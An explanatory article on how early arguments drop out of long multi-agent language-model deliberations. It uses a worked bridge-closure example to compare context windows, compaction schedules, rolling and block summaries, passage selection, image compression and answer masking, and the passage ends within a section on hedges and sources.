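# How early arguments are lost in long discussions between language models, and how to keep them in view

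## Why a long discussion outgrows what a model can see

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text. Developers sometimes have several of them discuss one question, each in its own role, hoping they will catch one another's errors before anybody acts on the answer. The transcript grows with every turn, but each model can take in only a fixed amount of text at once. When the transcript nears that limit, the software running the discussion has to cut or shorten the older part, and an argument from the first round can be lost before any participant has answered it. Arguments can also drop out of a discussion long before the limit, so length explains only part of the loss.

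### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Context Compaction Theory*). AI Toolbox's *claude context window token limits 2026* puts a million tokens at about 555,000 words, so 800 tokens would be roughly 440 words. The ratio varies with the model and the language.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and counts the instructions, the conversation so far and the reply toward it, including any reasoning the model writes before replying. Several of Anthropic's recent models have a window of one million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 200,000.

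A model retains nothing of a conversation between replies, so it has access only to the earlier turns that the software includes in its input again. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), an explanation of the coding assistant Pi, shows how this makes each request longer. The second request contains the instructions, the first message, everything the model wrote in reply and the new message. The third contains all of that and more. Eventually a request no longer fits in the model's context window, and the provider returns an error. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, but Anthropic still counts that text toward the context window.

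### How several models deliberate

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and some view of the discussion. A deliberation is a discussion in which several agents exchange arguments over rounds before a decision. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of such systems and found 151 distinct designs.

Most agents in these designs only argue, but 38% of the designs have a judge, 22% a summarizer and 17% a leader that manages turns. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a typical set of roles: an evidence reader extracts the answer from source text, a skeptic looks for inconsistencies, a verifier checks proposed answers against the question and the debate history, and a synthesizer writes the combined answer.

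Within a round, agents may speak one after another or all at once. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes a one-by-one setup in which the software pastes what the others have said into an agent's chat history when its turn comes. If all agents write simultaneously, speaking order has no effect, and each agent reads the others' turns only in the next round. Motger and colleagues found the two arrangements about equally common. In 72% of the designs, every agent's messages reach every other agent, and 86% of the designs pass messages on word for word.

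How far back an agent can read is a separate choice that is easy to overlook. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, the three agents see only the two most recent turns. They lose access to arguments from the opening round almost immediately, while the context window is still nearly empty.

The group decides in 52% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted, usually by majority vote, and a judge decides in 39%. Judges typically read the whole debate, though some receive only a summary. Under the voting protocols in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), the software uses the first agent's solution if the agents reach no decision within the maximum number of rounds.

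### The bridge example

Suppose a city asks five agents whether to close an old bridge for repairs. The agents are a structural engineer, a traffic planner, a budget officer, an emergency planner and a residents' representative. In each round, they read everything from earlier rounds and then all write at the same time. They vote at the end. In round 1, the emergency planner points out that closing the bridge would lengthen ambulance trips to the far bank. The other four focus on cost and load limits, and nobody ever replies to the ambulance point. It is then an unanswered claim, which means that no later turn has given a relevant reply to it.

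Suppose each turn is 800 tokens long, so a round adds 4,000. Suppose each agent also has 10,400 tokens of instructions, covering its role, the rules of the discussion and the city's briefing. That length is plausible, given that the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of every request) takes 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's walk-through of its coding agent Claude Code.

The software shortens the discussion when an agent's input reaches 80% of a 128,000-token window, which is 102,400 tokens. Subtracting the instructions leaves 92,000 tokens for discussion, or exactly 23 rounds. In general, with $n$ agents, $t$ tokens a turn, instructions of length $I$, a window $W$ and a trigger fraction $\theta$, the trigger comes after

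$$R = \left\lceil \frac{\theta W - I}{n t} \right\rceil$$

rounds.

The agents read far more than they write. In round $r$ each of them reads the $r-1$ rounds before it, so by the end of round $R$ the five have together read

$$n \cdot nt \cdot \frac{R(R-1)}{2}$$

tokens of discussion. For 23 rounds this is 5 × 4,000 × 253, about 5.06 million tokens, to produce a transcript of 92,000. The instructions, which every agent reads again every round, add another 1.2 million.

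| Context window | Trigger at 80% | Rounds until the trigger | Discussion tokens read by then, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 102,400 | 23 | 5.06 million |
| 200,000 | 160,000 | 38 | 14.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 198 | 390 million |

A million-token window therefore delays the trigger to round 198, later than most deliberations run. But the reading grows with the square of the number of rounds, so filling a window about eight times larger takes 77 times as much reading. More agents bring the trigger forward. With ten instead of five, the smaller window reaches it after 12 rounds.

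### What happens at the trigger

Compaction means replacing older text in a model's context with something shorter, usually a summary written by a language model. Software can also shorten a discussion in other ways, such as dropping old turns outright, but Tirmazi and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular agents use a language model to summarize. AWS's *Compaction* describes the process for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. When the input passes a threshold, the software generates a summary, stores it as a block and continues from there, leaving out all messages before the block.

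*CompactionRL* (2026) compacts the history once the remaining room, $C - |h_t|$, falls below a set threshold, where $C$ is the total token budget and $|h_t|$ is the length of the history so far. Inspect, a tool for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute, compacts by default at 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) give 90–95% as the usual range in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, so the bridge discussion compacts somewhat early.

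Some headroom is necessary for the next reply and the summary. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that in tests on small models without compaction, the most common failure was a long stretch of reasoning that used up the space left after the history. In the bridge case, the headroom is 25,600 tokens.

Once the trigger fires, the software sends the old turns to a model with a summarizing prompt. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used covers what the agent did, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, important technical decisions with their reasons, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". This list suits programming, but an objection that nobody took up fits none of its headings well, because it is neither a decision nor a task in progress. A summarizer could leave out the ambulance claim and still be following such a prompt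 correctly.

The summary then replaces the old turns. Many systems keep the latest turns word for word; Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens of them by default, according to Earendil. If the bridge software does the same and the summary is 4,000 tokens long, each agent's input changes as follows.

| Part of the input | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Rounds 1–18 | 72,000 | 4,000 (summary) |
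| Rounds 19–23 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 102,400 | 34,400 |

Rounds 1 to 18 contain 90 turns, so the summary has about 44 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. The discussion can run for another 17 rounds before the second compaction, which comes after round 40 and summarizes the first summary along with rounds 19 to 35. If the ambulance claim is missing from the first summary and hasn't come up since, the second summarizer cannot restore it. *You don't need long context* (2026) makes the general point that compacting a history loses information, and loses more when the history already contains a compaction.

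The record, meaning the complete stored text of the discussion, usually stays on disk whether or not any agent still sees it. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that agents still carry on from the summary because writing a fresh one from the full record for every query would be slow and expensive. They calculate that, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write for each query.

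Anyone judging the result therefore has to read more than the agents' current context. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors in a summary cannot be detected from the compacted context alone, so the summary has to be compared with the record. Sometimes even the summary is unreadable, as with OpenAI's server-side compaction, which returns an encrypted item. There may also be several summaries to check. Docker's agent software, for example, lets users configure compaction separately for each agent, so five agents that began with the same transcript could be arguing from five different versions of it by round 24.

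### Removed, overlooked and unrepeated claims

Compaction is only one way the ambulance claim can stop mattering. Three are worth distinguishing, because a study that demonstrates one may be irrelevant to the others.

A claim is removed when it is no longer in an agent's input. Salle and colleagues measured this with coding tasks whose prompts stated three rules against cheating. After the first compaction, about one of the three rules was missing from the summary on average, despite a request to keep constraints. Their agents worked alone and on software, so the rate does not carry over directly to arguments in a debate, but the mechanism is the same. Removal is also the easiest loss to verify, because one can check whether the exact text an agent received contains the claim.

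An overlooked claim is still in the input but has no effect on what the agent writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a decline in recall as the input grows, known as context rot, and attributes it partly to the models' design. The design relates every token to every other, so $n$ tokens produce $n^2$ pairs, and the model's capacity to track them gets "stretched thin". Models also get less training on long texts. By the trigger in round 23, a bridge agent's input has about 50 times as many pairs as it had after round 1. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and says models remain highly capable with long inputs, so an old claim has not necessarily been overlooked.

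This weakness limits how much a bigger window helps. With a million-token window, the ambulance claim would still be in every agent's input at round 150, but almost 600,000 tokens of later discussion would follow it. The same weakness can affect the summarizer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the whole and produces short, inconsistent summaries. To tell whether an agent overlooked a claim, one has to run the agent with and without it and compare the replies, because searching the text cannot reveal this.

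Finally, a claim can be lost because later turns do not repeat it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about a contested issue and tracked which facts still appeared in what the agents wrote. In fully connected discussions of news topics among GPT-4.1 agents, retention of the facts that mattered most to the issue fell from 1.00 to 0.32 in three rounds. This happened without compaction, even though the agents were prompted to hold on to the facts they knew. When the agents did not interact, the loss over three rounds was only 19%, so most of the loss in the discussions came from the interaction.

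It is sometimes harmless when participants stop mentioning a point, because somebody may have settled it. Counting the facts that are still mentioned doesn't distinguish settled points from neglected ones. The ambulance claim is different from a settled point because nobody has answered it, and nobody has repeated it either.

In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, each agent saw only its own last statement and the latest statements of the agents it was connected to. If no agent repeated a fact in one round, no agent saw it in the next. The bridge agents can reread round 1 until the first compaction, so they would probably lose facts more slowly. But being able to reread old text does not make an agent reply to it, which is the reason for keeping a ledger, a stored list of claims and replies that the software shows to the agents again.

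## Choosing how much of the record each agent sees

Before every turn, the software assembles the text an agent will read. It can send the complete record, cut it, shorten it or pick passages from it. Whoever runs the discussion sets the rule. The table shows seven such rules applied to round 24 of the bridge discussion, the first round after the trigger. In the middle four rows, the agent also gets rounds 19 to 23 word for word.

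| What a bridge agent receives | Tokens in round 24 | The ambulance claim from round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 102,400 | Present, with 88,000 tokens after it |
| Rounds 21–23 only | 22,400 | Gone since round 5 |
| One summary of rounds 1–18 | 34,400 | Present if the summarizer included it |
| A separate summary for each of rounds 1–18 | 39,000–55,000 | Same condition, with more room |
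| The quarter of rounds 1–18 most relevant to the current topic | 48,400 | Present if it looks relevant |
| Rounds 1–18 as 18 images | 35,000 | Present if legible |
| Everything except one turn in five, judged wrong | 84,000 | Present unless judged wrong |

Short inputs take less compute, and on some tasks they improve the answers. But the rules for choosing what each agent sees differ a lot in how they treat a point that no agent has responded to.

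### The full record

Sending everything cannot remove a claim. For a discussion that fits in the window, it is the rule to start from.

Showing each agent the whole record was a worse rule two years ago, because models accepted long inputs before they could use them well. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls that context windows jumped from about 128,000 tokens to a million with Google's Gemini 1.5, and that developers hoped to put everything in the context and let the model work out what mattered. Mai and Attia (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for long-context ability in *HELM Long Context* and noted that earlier long-context models had failed even to find a single item planted in a long text.

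The newest models do much better. In OpenAI's MRCR v2 test, a model must reproduce the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı* (Küstür, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs between 512,000 and a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra could very probably find the ambulance claim in a 600,000-token discussion if asked what the emergency planner had said in round 1.

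In a deliberation, though, an agent has to notice unprompted that an old objection bears on what it is about to write, and MRCR doesn't test that. Older evidence suggests that finding text and using it are separate abilities. In *Context length alone hurts LLM performance despite perfect retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell substantially as inputs grew, even when models had retrieved all the evidence exactly. The gap may have narrowed since then, but agents can still overlook an old claim. One simple precaution is to ask every agent before the vote which objections have had no reply, since that is closer to the kind of specific question on which current models score well.

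When agents see the full record, most of what they read is text they have already read, so caching greatly reduces the cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for cached text (text the provider has already processed and stored) and a 25% surcharge for storing it. Through round 23, the five bridge agents read about 6.3 million tokens including instructions, of which only 492,000 were new to the agent reading them. The input therefore costs about $63 without caching and $12 with it, and $12 is too little to justify shortening the record for a decision like closing a bridge.

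Caching works only while the beginning of the input stays the same, so a rule that edits old text loses part of the discount. Very long discussions can also incur surcharges. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists double the input price for any request above 272,000 input tokens, a threshold the bridge agents would cross in round 67.

### Only the latest rounds

If the software sends only the last three rounds, the input stops growing. A bridge agent reads 22,400 tokens in round 24 and would read the same amount in round 200. But the software also drops each argument after a fixed number of rounds, so from round 5 on, no agent can read the ambulance claim unless an agent has repeated it.

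For some work this hardly matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling the history while three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) searched for information to answer hard questions. The summary and deletion rules took effect when the history filled 30% of the window, while the self-timed rule let the model choose when. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of 150 questions, with the cost per question in brackets.

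| Rule | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% ($0.13) | 54.6% ($0.19) | 48.9% ($0.25) |
| Summarize | 41.5% ($0.05) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 54.7% ($0.14) |
| Delete everything | 38.2% ($0.03) | 57.5% ($0.04) | 52.1% ($0.09) |
| Keep the last three turns | 41.2% ($0.04) | 59.6% ($0.06) | 55.4% ($0.10) |
| Summarize, self-timed | 46.4% ($0.07) | 63.9% ($0.08) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

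For search agents, keeping only the last three turns worked about as well as summarizing at the same threshold. Even deleting the whole history worked better than keeping it, partly because agents that kept everything had to stop when the context window was full. Much of what a search agent reads turns out to be useless, so it can safely discard most of it. But an objection doesn't become irrelevant just because the discussion has moved on.

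There is less evidence from debates. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) varied what each agent could read while keeping the prompts and models fixed. Three agents, using models with 3 to 21 billion parameters, discussed economic events and forecast their effect on inflation. Under one protocol, each agent read only what others had already written in the current round. Under another, it read only the previous round. A third protocol added a judge model that ranked the agents after round 1 and silenced the lowest-ranked one in round 2. In a control condition, the agents did not read each other's contributions. Each protocol ran on the same 20 events with five random seeds, for 100 matched runs of two rounds.

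Reading the current round instead of the previous one made no significant difference. Agents that read the current round took a stance on another agent's view in slightly more of their turns (3.8 percentage points, p = 0.07). The differences in variety of wording (p = 0.16) and in how far the forecasts converged (p = 0.80) were not significant either. Silencing an agent clearly increased convergence, which was 0.29 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than when agents simply read the previous round. Some of that increase may be mechanical, since dropping one of three forecasts can shrink the spread even if no agent is persuaded.

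Two rounds are too few for an early claim to get lost, so the experiment can't show how little of the record agents can safely see. It also didn't measure whether the forecasts were right. But it does give a reason not to treat fast agreement as a sign that nothing is missing. The bridge agents might well have agreed sooner if a judge had silenced the emergency planner.

Showing each agent only the recent part of the record suits discussions in which rounds don't depend on earlier ones, such as repeated checks of the latest draft of a document. It works poorly when the final vote depends on arguments from the whole discussion.

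### One rolling summary

A summary can include something from every round in little space, but its length is hard to control. In *Parallel Context Compaction*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues had four open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters summarize histories built from two question-answering datasets.

| Tokens in | Average tokens out | Output as share of input |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
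| 16,384 | 2,087 | 12.7% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The input grew 48-fold but the output only about threefold, possibly because the models learned from summaries about a page long, whatever the length of the source. The measured averages suggest that a summary of the 72,000 tokens in bridge rounds 1 to 18 would be 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long, rather than the 4,000 assumed so far. That is about 24 to 34 tokens per turn.

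Asking for a more detailed summary has a limited effect. Cim and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt barely matters, although their figures include an exception. When they changed the prompt from concise to very detailed, gpt-oss-120B's summary of a 96,000-token history grew from 0.8% of the input to a still small 4.2%.

The same request can also produce quite different summaries. Cim and colleagues repeated each compaction ten times and found that the summaries varied more when the input was longer. With inputs of 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summary's length was between 20% and 34% of the mean, depending on the model. With 96,000 tokens, it was between 43% and 172%. The summaries' average similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical content, fell from between 0.65 and 0.83 to between 0.47 and 0.62. Whether a summary keeps the ambulance claim is therefore partly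 luck, so a single successful test of the summarizer shows little.

Summaries also lose some kinds of content more easily than others. Still, a rolling summary is reasonable when the record no longer fits, the agents mainly need the general course of the discussion, and something outside the summary tracks open objections.

### Separate summaries of blocks

Cim and colleagues propose parallel compaction. The software cuts the history into blocks of equal length and sends one summarizing request per block, at the same time. The request for block $k$ contains blocks 1 to $k$, with markers around block $k$. The model can use the earlier blocks as background but summarizes only the marked one. The software then joins the summaries in order.

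With blocks of 4,000 tokens, the old part of the bridge discussion divides into 18 blocks, one per round. At this block size, gpt-oss-120B's combined summaries on one dataset came to between 12% and 34% of the input, depending on the level of detail specified in the prompt. At the same percentages, the summaries of the bridge discussion would total about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens. Round 1 would get 500 to 1,400 tokens for its five turns, whereas a single summary would have to cover all 90 turns. The drawback is that the next compaction would come sooner, after 12 to 16 more rounds instead of 17.

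Cim and colleagues tested whether this preserves more by summarizing 100,000-token contexts and having a judge model assess whether each summary still contained the information needed to answer certain questions. Accuracy rose steadily as the blocks got smaller. But smaller blocks also produced longer summaries, so the improvement may come from the extra length alone.

The effect on speed depends on the model. With 4,000-token blocks, Llama-3.3-70B finished a complete run on one dataset in 267 seconds instead of 374, but gpt-oss-20B took 105 seconds instead of 87.

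Claims can still disappear, but a quiet early round and a long later argument are no longer summarized together in the same few sentences. This makes block summaries a better default than one summary of everything when a discussion no longer fits in the context window. For a deliberation, it seems sensible to end blocks where rounds end, so that no turn is split. It also seems sensible to keep finished block summaries unchanged at the next compaction, whereas the published procedure would divide the whole conversation again, including the old summaries.

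### Passages selected for the current question

The software can also keep the original wording of passages relevant to the current question and leave out the rest. Exact wording matters for load limits and cost figures. However, an omitted passage may be essential for a later question.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, measured how much this matters. They took 300 short texts with 3,355 questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test. For each text, they treated one question as known and hid the others. The model gpt-6-luna estimated how likely each sentence was to be needed to answer the known question, and the software kept the highest-scoring sentences, up to a quarter of the text. For comparison, they deleted random sentences until the same number of tokens remained. The model then answered all the questions from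 what was left.

Selection beat random deletion by 11.4 percentage points on the known question. On the later questions there was no detectable difference overall: selection scored 0.4 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.5 to +0.6. But it scored 4.3 points higher on the later questions that shared evidence with the known one. It scored 2.9 points lower on the others, because it had kept only 18% of their evidence, compared with 25% under random deletion.

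One of the texts is about the poet Pushkin. The known question was whether he was a published and recognized author, so the selector kept two sentences about his early literary success. A later question was what was happening with him in 1820. The answer, that he was transferred out of the capital, was in a sentence the selector had dropped but random deletion happened to keep.

The final vote in a deliberation is a later question of this kind. If rounds 19 to 23 are about cost, a selector will tend to pick passages about cost. The ambulance claim never became a topic, so it never looks relevant. Selecting by topic therefore tends to remove the claims that nobody took up.

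Results were different for recorded customer-service sessions, where later steps required exact order or product numbers. Selection beat random deletion by 22.3 points on those steps, while LLMLingua-2, a tool that deletes single words without looking at any question, showed no detectable gain. On the later MultiRC questions, LLMLingua-2 had beaten random sentence deletion by 12.5 points. It drops mostly grammatical words, which leaves room for more content words. It would be risky to use on arguments, where losing one "not" can reverse a claim.

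Yao and colleagues also tested summaries of the same length written by two models. When the prompt asked for summaries useful for unknown later questions, they beat random deletion on those questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points. When it asked for summaries useful for the known question, one model's summaries did 2.9 points worse than random deletion on the later questions, and the other's did not do detectably better. A prompt for summarizing a deliberation should therefore not mention the topic of the current round.

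Since the record stays on disk, the software could fetch missing passages later. Yao and colleagues tried this with the customer-service sessions. Accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 88.8% with the full history, and the model read slightly more text than the full history contained. Retrieval works best for an agent that knows what it is looking for, such as a verifier checking a load figure. It should supplement another view of the discussion, because an agent cannot request a claim it doesn't suspect exists.

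### The discussion as images

Some models accept images as well as text, and a picture of a page can take fewer tokens than the words on it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, used this idea to build DebateOCR, which draws the debate history on a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image with labels for agents and rounds. Two existing vision models extract features from the image, and a small additional network converts them into 256 tokens that the debating model can process. Only the small network needs training, and it learns by reconstructing text from images of that text.

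Wu and colleagues tested five-round debates among three agents, using four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on two mathematics tests and one science test. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Form of the history | Input tokens | Seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59,200 | 131 | 77.6% |
| Summary after every round | 19,600 | 139 | 80.2% |
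| Images | 4,500 | 58 | 81.3% |

Across the tests, images cut the input by more than 92% compared with full text, and they gave the highest accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The saving is more convincing than the accuracy gain. By round 5 the full text no longer fit in the context window, so Wu and colleagues truncated it, which may partly explain why images gave higher accuracy. Some accuracy figures also don't match. For the same model, image size and mathematics test, the main results give 46.8% and a comparison of image sizes gives 76.3%.

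Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why compression might be harmless. If each agent's compressed history preserves the relevant information with probability $p > 1/2$, then $K$ agents together come close to having all of it with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-2K(p-1/2)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, this guarantees only 42% for three agents and 59% for five. The argument also relies on different agents losing different things, which is doubtful if they all read the same picture, because a line too small for one is probably too small for the others.

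Longer discussions are harder to fit legibly on one image. Rounds 1 to 18 of the bridge discussion contain about 40,000 words, so a single image of this size would have only about four pixels per character. Using one image per round would allow almost 80 pixels per character and take 4,600 tokens in total, about as many as were assumed for the summary earlier. But five-round tests on school problems can't show that agents would follow an argument across 18 images.

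If a claim is illegible in an image, the agent effectively loses it, and nobody can detect the loss by searching the agent's input for the words. Images best suit people who run their own open-weight models, hold many short debates and care mainly about cost. They are a bad fit when someone may later need to establish what each agent could read.

### Leaving out answers judged wrong

Old text can also do harm. Breunig describes "context poisoning", in which an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it. The example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the 1996 version of *Pokémon Red*, in which the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade. In the 2004 remake, the player has to give him tea instead. The model lost many hours repeatedly trying to find the tea, which its version of the game didn't require.

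Agents in a debate can pass such errors to each other. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, show a case in which an agent had the right answer to a mathematics problem in round 1, read another agent's wrong answer and switched to a wrong one in round 2. They model the effect by assuming that an agent who reads $N_e$ wrong answers responds correctly with probability

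$$e^{-\alpha N_e},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means that errors mislead the agent less. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the probability is 61% after one wrong answer, 37% after two and 22% after three. This is a simplification, and it implies that an agent who reads only correct answers never makes a mistake. But it explains why adding agents may not help: if most of them are wrong, more agents means more misleading text.

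Their remedy is to hide suspect answers before the next round, and they tried two ways of choosing which to hide. In the first, the model marks each earlier answer as right, wrong or uncertain. In the second, the software keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure that is lower when the model assigned higher probabilities to the words it wrote. The marking used 13% to 41% more tokens than an ordinary debate in most cases, while the perplexity rule used about 30% fewer.

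The results, from debates with three agents and two rounds, are mixed. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the perplexity rule raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 9.0 points to 80.2%. With the stronger QwQ-32B, it lowered accuracy on the same test from 79.2% to 75.0%. Both methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.8% to 89.0%. A majority vote among six answers, each generated without seeing any others, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 82.0% on MATH, more than debate achieved with or without masking.

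These tests all have answer keys, which most deliberations lack. Without one, masking could remove a specialist's lone objection, which can look a lot like an error. The perplexity rule would remove four of the five bridge turns after each round, whatever they contained. Masking is worth considering for claims that somebody can check, such as a miscalculated load limit. Even then, it is safer to replace the claim with a short note that it was wrong and why, so that a mistaken rejection remains visible.

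### When to compact

Any rule for shortening old text must also specify when to shorten it. Waiting until the context window is almost full keeps the original wording in view longest, but it also keeps stale or mistaken text in view on every turn until then. It also gives the summarizer a long input, for which its output is least predictable.

Compacting early or at fixed intervals can interrupt unfinished work. Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to identify a mushroom from several clues. A scheduled summary dropped four facts the agent had already verified, and it guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of the correct "Medusa mushroom". In another test, a small model summarized its work 12 times while solving olympiad problems. Its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times across these summaries, and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Frequent compaction also takes more time. Cim and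 colleagues found that a threshold of 16,000 tokens led to 15 compactions, which took 51% to 62% of the running time. A threshold of 96,000 led to two, which took 9% to 14%.

If agents write simultaneously and the software summarizes at the end of a round, early compaction also condenses that round's claims before anyone can answer them. Keeping the latest rounds word for word avoids this, at least for claims that get a prompt reply.

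The remaining option is to let the model choose when to compact. Li and colleagues periodically asked their models whether to compact, and told them to do so when they had finished a part of the task or were converging on an answer, and to wait when they were in the middle of a derivation or stuck. With these conditions, GLM-4.7-Flash reached the 46.4% shown in the table of search results. Without them it scored 41.0%, no better than with summaries at a fixed threshold. Even with the conditions, there is room for improvement. On the olympiad problems, self-timed compaction scored 45.5%, while a hypothetical rule that skipped a scheduled summary whenever the current answer was right scored 52.9%.

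These agents worked alone, and the risk is different in a group. After a few rounds without any mention of ambulances, a model could easily treat the matter as finished. Li and colleagues require the model to support each condition with a verbatim quotation from the history. A deliberation could similarly require the model to quote the reply that settled an objection before counting it as settled.

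## What repeated summarizing keeps and what it removes

If the bridge discussion continues after its second compaction, the software compacts it again after rounds 57, 74 and 91. A claim from round 1 is then still in view in round 92 only if all five summaries keep it, and four of those are based on an earlier summary. Researchers have studied this kind of repetition by passing a text from model to model, as in the children's game of telephone. The resulting texts tend to keep names and headline figures but usually lose qualifications, sources and minority views.

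### One news article, a hundred relays

In the most detailed of these experiments, described in *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash read a text and write a message about it. They gave only that message to a fresh copy of the model, which wrote the next message, and continued this way for 100 steps. They told each copy to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They ran each chain 100 times.

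Their first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They tracked 26 elements, including hedges (words such as "likely" that mark a statement as uncertain). After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 elements, or 34%, remained. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the number then stayed close to nine. The text shrank to about 50 words. The half-life in the table is the number of steps after which an element of that type had a 50% chance of remaining.

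| Type of element | Number tracked | Left after 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | 100% | Over 100 |
| Sums of money, quantities | 4 | Over 50% | Over 100 |
| Organization | 1 | 50% | Over 100 |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 8 | 25–50% | 7–57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 7 | Under 25% | 1–3 |
| Claims, hedges | 5 | Under 25% | 1 |

Some of these categories contain a single element from a single article, so the broad contrast is more reliable than the exact order. Whether a detail belongs to the main story also seems to matter more than its type. Percentages did badly as a category, but 88% of people who read the final text could give the share of residents who supported the project. Only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, even though quantities did well.

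A councilman's objection is the part of the article most like the ambulance claim. He voted against the project, called its timeline unrealistic, and warned of cost overruns, citing an earlier project that went 40% over budget. Only 1% of people who read the final text could identify him. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the message for a human reader, but this restored almost nothing because the model no longer had the missing details.

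### How many summaries a claim survives

Suppose each summary keeps a claim with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. The probability that the claim is still there after $k$ summaries is then

$$p^k.$$

If the summarizer keeps four claims out of five each time ($p = 0.8$), the ambulance claim has about a one-in-three chance of being in the fifth summary ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

This model shows how quickly small losses add up, but it doesn't fit the library article. For 8.8 of 26 elements to remain after 100 steps, $p$ would have to be about 0.989. That would leave about 21 elements after 20 steps, but Ghafouri and Ferrara found about nine. Matching the nine elements at step 20 requires a $p$ of about 0.948, which would leave 0.1 elements after 100 steps.

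One reason for the poor fit is that different elements have different chances of survival. Imagine that nine elements are permanent and the other 17 have a half-life of one step. The expected number left is then

$$9 + 17 \times 0.5^k,$$

which is 17.5 after one step, 9.5 after five and almost exactly 9 after 20. This has the right shape, with a fast loss followed by a plateau. It also means that an average retention rate can be misleading. An element with a half-life of 57 steps has a 94% chance of surviving five summaries. With a half-life of three steps the chance is 31%, and with a half-life of one step it is 3%.

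The plateau may also reflect the length of the text. Once a message is down to 50 words, there is little left to cut, and the model may just repeat it. This wouldn't protect claims in a deliberation, because new arguments keep arriving. At every compaction of the bridge discussion, the old summary and 17 new rounds have to fit into the space the old summary had. So I wouldn't assume a claim is safe because it survived the first two or three summaries.

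A claim can also come back after a summary has dropped it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, set up chains of eight agents that played small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a 300-character note for the next. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, a rule that was correct in one note was correct in the next 89% of the time, and a rule missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time. If $a$ is the first of these probabilities and $b$ the second, the share of rules in the notes settles at

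$$\frac{b}{1 - a + b} = \frac{0.14}{0.25} = 56\%,$$

ignoring the few rules that the notes got wrong. Liu observed about 50% from the fifth note on.

Liu's agents could rediscover a missing rule by playing. In the bridge discussion, the emergency planner could bring up ambulances again, since the role hasn't changed. But if nobody raises the point again, $b$ is zero and the claim's chance of surviving keeps falling with every summary, as in the simple model.

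### Hedges and sources

Suppose the emergency planner said that, according to the ambulance service, closing the bridge would probably add six minutes to each trip. A summary could keep the six minutes and drop both "probably" and the ambulance service. The other agents then couldn't tell whether the figure was an estimate or a measurement, and they wouldn't know whom to ask about it.

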